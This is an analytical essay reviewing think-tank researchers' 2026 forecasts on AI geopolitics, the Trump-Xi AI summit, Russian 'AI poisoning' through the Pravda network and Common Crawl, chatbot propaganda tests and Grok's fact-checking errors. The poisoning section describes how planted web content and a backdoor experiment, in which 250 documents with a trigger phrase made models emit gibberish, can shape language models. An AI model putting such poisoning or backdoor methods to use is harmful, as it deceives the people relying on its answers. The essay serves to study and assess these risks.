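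Russia also wants to export these systems. Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads the country's AI effort, told Reuters in June that it was looking to countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that want their own AI but can't afford to build it. The bank admitted its first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, but promised they would be cheaper and easier to adapt.

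Buziashvili thinks customers may get much less independence than the name suggests. Russia itself relies on foreign technology. Its imports of AI-related chips were 84% lower in 2024 than before the 2022 invasion, not counting some shipments through other countries, and in May 2026 Sberbank was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat. The law doesn't specify whether a foreign government would receive a copy of a model that it could run and change itself, or only access to a service in Russia. In the second case, Moscow could control updates and filters, and Russian law could give the state access to customers' data.

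The buyer may also be a danger. An authoritarian government could ask for a system that hides opposition material, labels protests as security threats or flags people who ask sensitive questions, and it might see Russian political filtering as a selling point.

Buziashvili is persuasive about the terms of the offer but less so about its reach, because she names no government that has bought one of these systems. Her questions about updates, data and control also apply to American and Chinese exports. In the collection by Brooking and colleagues, Tess deBlanc-Knowles treats exporting the full American "stack" of chips, cloud services and models mainly as a way for the United States to compete with China, and thinks China's free models may give it an edge. A country that chose either supplier would still depend on another country. Trisha Ray of the GeoTech Center is less worried about that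 dependence. She argues that building everything at home would be expensive and wasteful, and that governments should decide which parts to build, buy or share.

Scott shows that owning the technology doesn't ensure accountability, even in democracies. In September 2026, he and Richard Woods argued that the European Union lacks a funded, independent body to hold its own technology investments democratically accountable, according to DFRLab. Komaitis wants more regional control and Ray wants selective dependence, while Buziashvili and Scott ask who can check the people in control. Their question seems more important, because a regional AI system without independent oversight could serve a censor just as well as a foreign one could.

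### Thibaut on China

Kenton Thibaut connects China's influence over what people read with its influence over the equipment they use to read it. In February 2026, Thibaut, Iria Puyosa and Komaitis described the Digital Silk Road, China's program of digital projects abroad, as central to its dealings with poorer countries on infrastructure and, increasingly, AI. Thibaut favors competing with Chinese money as part of the response. In a January article, Thibaut and Jochai Ben-Avie assessed new powers that Congress had given the US development finance agency to counter Chinese lending for digital infrastructure, and recommended next steps for the agency.

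In January's forecasts from Brooking and colleagues, Thibaut also predicted that Chinese influence operations using AI-generated text, audio and video would become larger and more persistent, particularly against Taiwan. Private contractors and networks of fake accounts already distribute such material. Thibaut expected the operations to run continuously and to mix AI output with messages chosen by people, which would make them harder to trace to Beijing. Chinese diplomats would dismiss accusations as politically motivated. The forecast is about what China will try, not how many Taiwanese voters it will persuade, and the studies of Russian accounts in 2016 showed that the amount of material is a poor guide to its effect.

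The Atlantic Council's *Examining China’s narrative infrastructure and global influence* (2026) announces the launch of a new report on the institutions, technologies and distribution channels that carry Beijing's preferred stories abroad, from state media and local partnerships to platforms and AI. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) gives the launch date as 7 December. Thibaut is due to discuss the report with Katja Drinhausen of the Mercator Institute for China Studies.

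### Would Trump and Xi slow AI down?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay saying that leading laboratories "must slow the pace" at which they make models more capable. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Elon Musk agreed within hours and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. Amodei and Altman also wanted the US government to coordinate with China's, and President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping on 24 September.

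Neither government seemed interested. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering". Experts thought a deal unlikely, according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026).

Thibaut was slightly more hopeful that same day in the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose headline also advises against counting them out. Thibaut saw some hope because fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the meeting's agenda.

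One obstacle was Chinese suspicion of the companies' motives. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, argued that the companies wanted to protect their market dominance, and noted that they were still adding computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares. In another Global Times article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate were trying to contain China. American officials made this easier to believe. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because the country would lose its edge over China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories held accountable but also stressed staying ahead.

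The companies may well have had both commercial and safety reasons. But whatever the motive, a slowdown that preserves an American lead is a poor offer to Beijing, and Xi would presumably want something in return.

The summit's outcome fits Thibaut's forecast, but the forecast was cautious enough to fit several outcomes. The two leaders agreed to create a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, describes an "incident line" for AI emergencies and concludes that neither side intends to slow down. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, was harsher and thought people might remember the summit as a "fatal blunder". A hotline is worth having because it could stop an accident from turning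 into a military crisis, but it would not slow the work that might cause the accident.

García Herrero also complains that Europe and the rest of the world had no part in the conversation. Thibaut's and Komaitis's approaches differ on this point. If the main danger comes from the most advanced models, Washington and Beijing matter most, because American and Chinese companies make nearly all of them. But a deal between two presidents won't help much if the main danger is how AI treats people in places its makers barely know, though Komaitis's regional networks might.

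The White House produced a voluntary accord, and Trump appeared with Amodei and other AI executives on 29 September. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* calls the accord's safeguards sensible, including independent evaluators and oversight by company boards, but objects that it doesn't compel anyone to adopt them. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* similarly argued on 2 October 2026 that the accord needed binding enforcement or federal oversight. Johnson, by contrast, had said the companies could regulate themselves.

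The accord came less than three weeks after Amodei's essay. It was the kind of hurried response to a crisis that Jackson's initiative was meant to make unnecessary. Companies can still ignore the accord's promises if they find them costly.

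## What the leaders have said about AI, and how it has held up

In January 2026 Emerson Brooking, then DFRLab's director of strategy, forecast that "AI poisoning", placing material where AI models will take it in so that their answers repeat it, would become a mainstream issue within the year. In the collection he wrote with colleagues, he gave Russia's Pravda network as the main example and wrote that "the strategy is working". AI poisoning got plenty of attention in 2026, but the evidence that it works is weaker than he suggested.

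### From a Russian website to a chatbot

The Pravda network is a set of websites that copy Russian state media and Telegram posts in bulk, often with machine translation, and aim them at more than eighty countries. DFRLab's *The Pravda network* counts more than 3.7 million articles. Brooking thinks nobody will read most of them. The sites seem to be meant for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for search engines and AI developers.

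The copied claims can then reach a chatbot through its training or through live search. Developers train models on huge archives of web pages, which may include the claims. Many chatbots also search the web while answering a question and may find the claims there. Wikipedia and Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X, can pass the claims on through either route.

A company can block a known propaganda site from its live searches, but it can't easily remove what a model learned in training. Brooking's forecast was mostly about training, and it depended on two further premises.

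Brooking thought that training data runs about two years behind events, so articles from 2024 would start to affect answers in 2026. Two years is too long as a general rule. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 with data up to December 2023, a lag of seven months, although people keep using models long after their release. If the usual lag is shorter than Brooking thought, tests in 2025 and 2026 should already have shown some of the effect.

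His other premise was that nobody can reliably audit a deployed model. This is mostly right for models whose developers keep the data and internal workings secret. Lawfare adds that chatbot errors occur in private conversations, which leave no public posts for researchers to find. Outsiders can still test a chatbot's answers or search the public archives that developers use, and DFRLab has tried both.

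### What DFRLab found

The lab's first attempt was a joint study with CheckFirst, a Finnish company that investigates disinformation. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), Amaury Lesplingart and Valentin Châtelet reported 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Nearly four-fifths were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and only 133 were in English.

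They also found 153 Community Notes that linked to the Pravda network, most of them to debunk its sites. Brooking later cited these notes as evidence that the strategy was working, but they are better evidence that X's users had noticed the propaganda.

Lesplingart and Châtelet tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. None warned users about the network or refused to direct them to it, even when the chatbot's own sources included reports exposing the operation. That is a real failure, but the researchers called this a "simple test" and gave no error rate, so it can't show how often an ordinary question produces a false answer. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* nevertheless says that the operation "succeeds" in polluting AI models.

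In April 2026 the lab examined training data directly in *Pravda in the pipeline*, which Brooking contributed to. The paper audited Common Crawl, a public archive that releases roughly 2 billion items a month and supplies many AI developers. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site makes collection easy by publishing a directory of its pages for crawlers to follow.

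The growth is striking, but 40,000 pages are only one fifty-thousandth of one month's crawl. Developers also filter what they use, so a page in the archive may never reach a model.

To see what had got through, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it could supply the rest. It used the base version, which continues a text and hasn't had the training that turns a model into a chatbot. The model completed an article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. The article made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times in 2023.

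DFRLab got nothing from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, had reached Common Crawl without their text, because the crawler didn't run the code that loads it.

The audit therefore shows that some state propaganda got into one model. It couldn't show this for Pravda, because the network published most of its articles after Llama's training data ends. A model that can recite an article also won't necessarily present its claims as true. The test that matters is asking the model whether the laboratories exist, and DFRLab didn't report doing that.

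### Can 250 documents change what a model believes?

Brooking also relied on an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

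Models of every size trained on 250 poisoned documents learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models saw over twenty times more clean text than the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data, but the attack still worked.

This is an important result about sabotage, but planting a trigger is very different from changing a model's beliefs about the news. The trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts it. A false claim about Ukraine has to compete with all the other training data about the war, and it has to affect answers to questions phrased in thousands of ways, without a secret phrase to set it off.

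DFRLab overstated the result in two other ways. It called 13 billion parameters "very large", though the Llama model in its own audit has 405 billion. It also wrote that only a full retrain can cure poisoned training. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

Better evidence that propaganda can shift a model's answers comes from *State media control influences large language models*, by Hannah Waight and colleagues, which Nature published in July 2026. According to UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say*, they found that a major training dataset contained more than 3.1 million documents that closely overlapped with Chinese state-coordinated media, about 1.64% of its Chinese-language text. Commercial models also gave more positive answers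 about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

Brooking was right that states can influence models through training data. The Chinese government controls much of what is published in Chinese about Chinese politics, an advantage Pravda lacks, so its censorship at home may poison AI models more effectively than a network of spam sites abroad.

Developers can filter some of this material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers excluded the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions. They knew of no earlier model trained with such a filter.

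### How often chatbots repeat the claims

The best-known estimate came from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In March 2025 it reported that ten leading chatbots repeated Pravda's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids*, a study published that October in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, disputed this. It argued that NewsGuard hadn't published all its questions, had used obscure ones, and had counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they flagged it as disinformation.

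They put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the Pravda citations came in answers to very specific questions that reliable sources hadn't covered. They attributed the citations to these "data voids" and found little sign of deliberate manipulation.

Three tests from 2026 help explain the disagreement. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, describes a test by the British think tank Demos that used claims from one sanctioned Russian operation. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested subjects chosen for having little or no mainstream coverage.

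| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMs grooming or data voids* | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | 5% supported a false claim |
| NPR | 6 chatbots, 30 questions | About 25% failed to debunk the claim clearly |
| Miller | 5 models, 3,000 answers | 16.6% served the operation's aim |
| GDI | 2 models, 128 answers each | About 20% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 34% (Mistral Large) presented a claim as true |

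The rates mostly reflect the choice of questions. Chatbots do fairly well on stories that journalists have covered and badly on those they haven't. Researchers chose questions likely to produce errors, so none of these figures measures how often ordinary users get a false answer. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* made a similar complaint about leading questions in the Demos report.

Data voids and manipulation are compatible explanations, though, because inventing an event also creates a data void around it. GDI asked Mistral whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It hadn't, so no mainstream outlet had reported a capture, and only Russian sites had covered the subject. Mistral sometimes answered that Russia had taken the village and sometimes that there was no evidence of it.

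GDI's findings also cast doubt on the easiest remedy, blocking sites from the model's searches. When GDI blocked 191 sites, they almost disappeared from Claude's search results, but Claude agreed with the false claims about as often as before. The sample was only 34 pairs of answers, but it suggests that the claims had spread to other sites or that the model was getting them some other way.

NPR made the most useful comparison, between chatbots and search engines, because people who don't ask a chatbot will probably use a search engine. The chatbots challenged false stories more often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both.

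Brooking's forecast of mainstream attention looks right. NPR and Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) both covered the subject that summer. The forecast wasn't very bold, since Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) had appeared ten months earlier. He also expected poisoned answers to become more common, but there is no good way to tell whether they have, because nobody seems to have asked chatbots the same questions year after year. The 2026 tests also can't confirm his account of training data, because chatbots that search the web may have found the claims there.

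### Grok and the war between Israel and Iran

Chatbots can also mislead people without any poisoning. In DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), Esteban Ponce de León and a pseudonymous coauthor studied Grok's answers to X users and identified about 130,000 of its posts on the conflict from 12 to 15 June 2025. Nearly half concerned misinformation or verification, so people were using Grok as a fact-checker.

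The large number reflects what people asked about, not how often Grok was wrong. The error rate comes from one AI-generated video of a ruined airport, which had over 6.8 million views. Grok replied to questions about it 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of its replies accepted that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute.

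After users added the note, Grok cited it 67 times to say that the video was fake, although it still made some mistakes. With another fake video, Grok relied on accurate news reports of real strikes and wrongly concluded that the footage was real. Grok depended on someone having already checked the particular video, a problem much like a data void.

Grok's record was still uneven in 2026. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reported new failures after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok sometimes missed manipulated material but also gave accurate answers citing professional fact-checkers, including the Persian-language service Factnameh. The study examined only replies that mentioned Factnameh, so it can't show whether Grok had improved overall.

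### Can AI produce new knowledge?

Brookie and Brooking made broader claims about AI in interviews that the Atlantic Council published in early 2026. Brookie said AI "cannot produce new information" or expand the knowledge it trains on, though it can find new insights and trends in that knowledge.

As a general claim, this is wrong. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

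Brookie could reply that a proof only draws out what the axioms already imply, but by that standard human mathematicians don't produce new information either. His claim makes more sense for the facts that DFRLab investigates. A model can't work out who shelled a building by reasoning alone; someone has to supply a photograph, a witness's account or a satellite image.

He also thought it "highly likely" that people would achieve general AI. He didn't define the term or give a clear deadline, so the forecast is too vague to test. It is also hard to reconcile with his other claim, since a system that could never add to human knowledge would hardly count as general.

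### Brooking's ceiling

Brooking expected AI progress to slow and soon reach "something that feels like a ceiling". He argued that AI had improved because companies kept using exponentially more computing power and energy, which they couldn't do forever.

The slowdown Brooking predicted hadn't arrived by November 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index, and the best score on it had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. Brooking may still be right eventually, because he gave no date beyond "soon" and his point about energy and money is reasonable.

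In January, Ponce de León made a more precise forecast that models might begin to reach near-maximum scores on established tests, and they did. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where the best score had been about 5% in July 2025. That leaves the test little room to measure further improvement in models.

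Brooking suggested watching the context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. He said it had grown from about 4,000 characters at ChatGPT's launch to 100,000 a year later and up to 2 million by early 2026. Context windows are usually measured in tokens, which are word fragments, so the real amounts of text are several times larger. He thought further exponential growth might put AI on a path to general intelligence.

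Window size is a measurable sign, but perhaps not a very good one. The first version of the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines, far more than a window of 2 million tokens could hold. Systems can evidently do very large jobs by dividing them up or storing work elsewhere, so capability can grow quickly even if the window doesn't.

### Who gets access, and who does the thinking

Brooking also worried that the best systems would become so expensive that only a few people could use them. Access did narrow at times in 2026. In the clearest case, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April because of its hacking ability, as Epoch AI described in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards. Brooking was right to expect restrictions, but so far security has been at least as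 important a reason as cost.

He said a policymaker would be "very poorly served" by asking a chatbot what will happen next. Researchers could test this by scoring chatbots and people on the same forecasting questions. The Atlantic Council put questions from its survey of 447 experts to chatbots, but those questions were about the world in 2036, so nobody can score the answers for another decade.

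His deeper fear was that people would hand over their judgment anyway. He said AI might never predict the future well, but might seem good enough that people stopped trying to predict it themselves. They could then get stuck considering only the futures suggested by a machine trained on past human knowledge. The mathematical results weaken part of this argument, because models have already gone beyond what people knew, but they don't show that people will keep thinking for themselves.

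Some evidence suggests that reliance on chatbots is growing. International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* cites a 2026 Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of people, and 17% of those aged 18 to 24, used chatbots for news. But people who use a chatbot don't necessarily defer to it. X users kept asking Grok about the airport video after it had called the video a likely fake. Some may have wanted a machine to decide for them, while others may not have believed its first answer.
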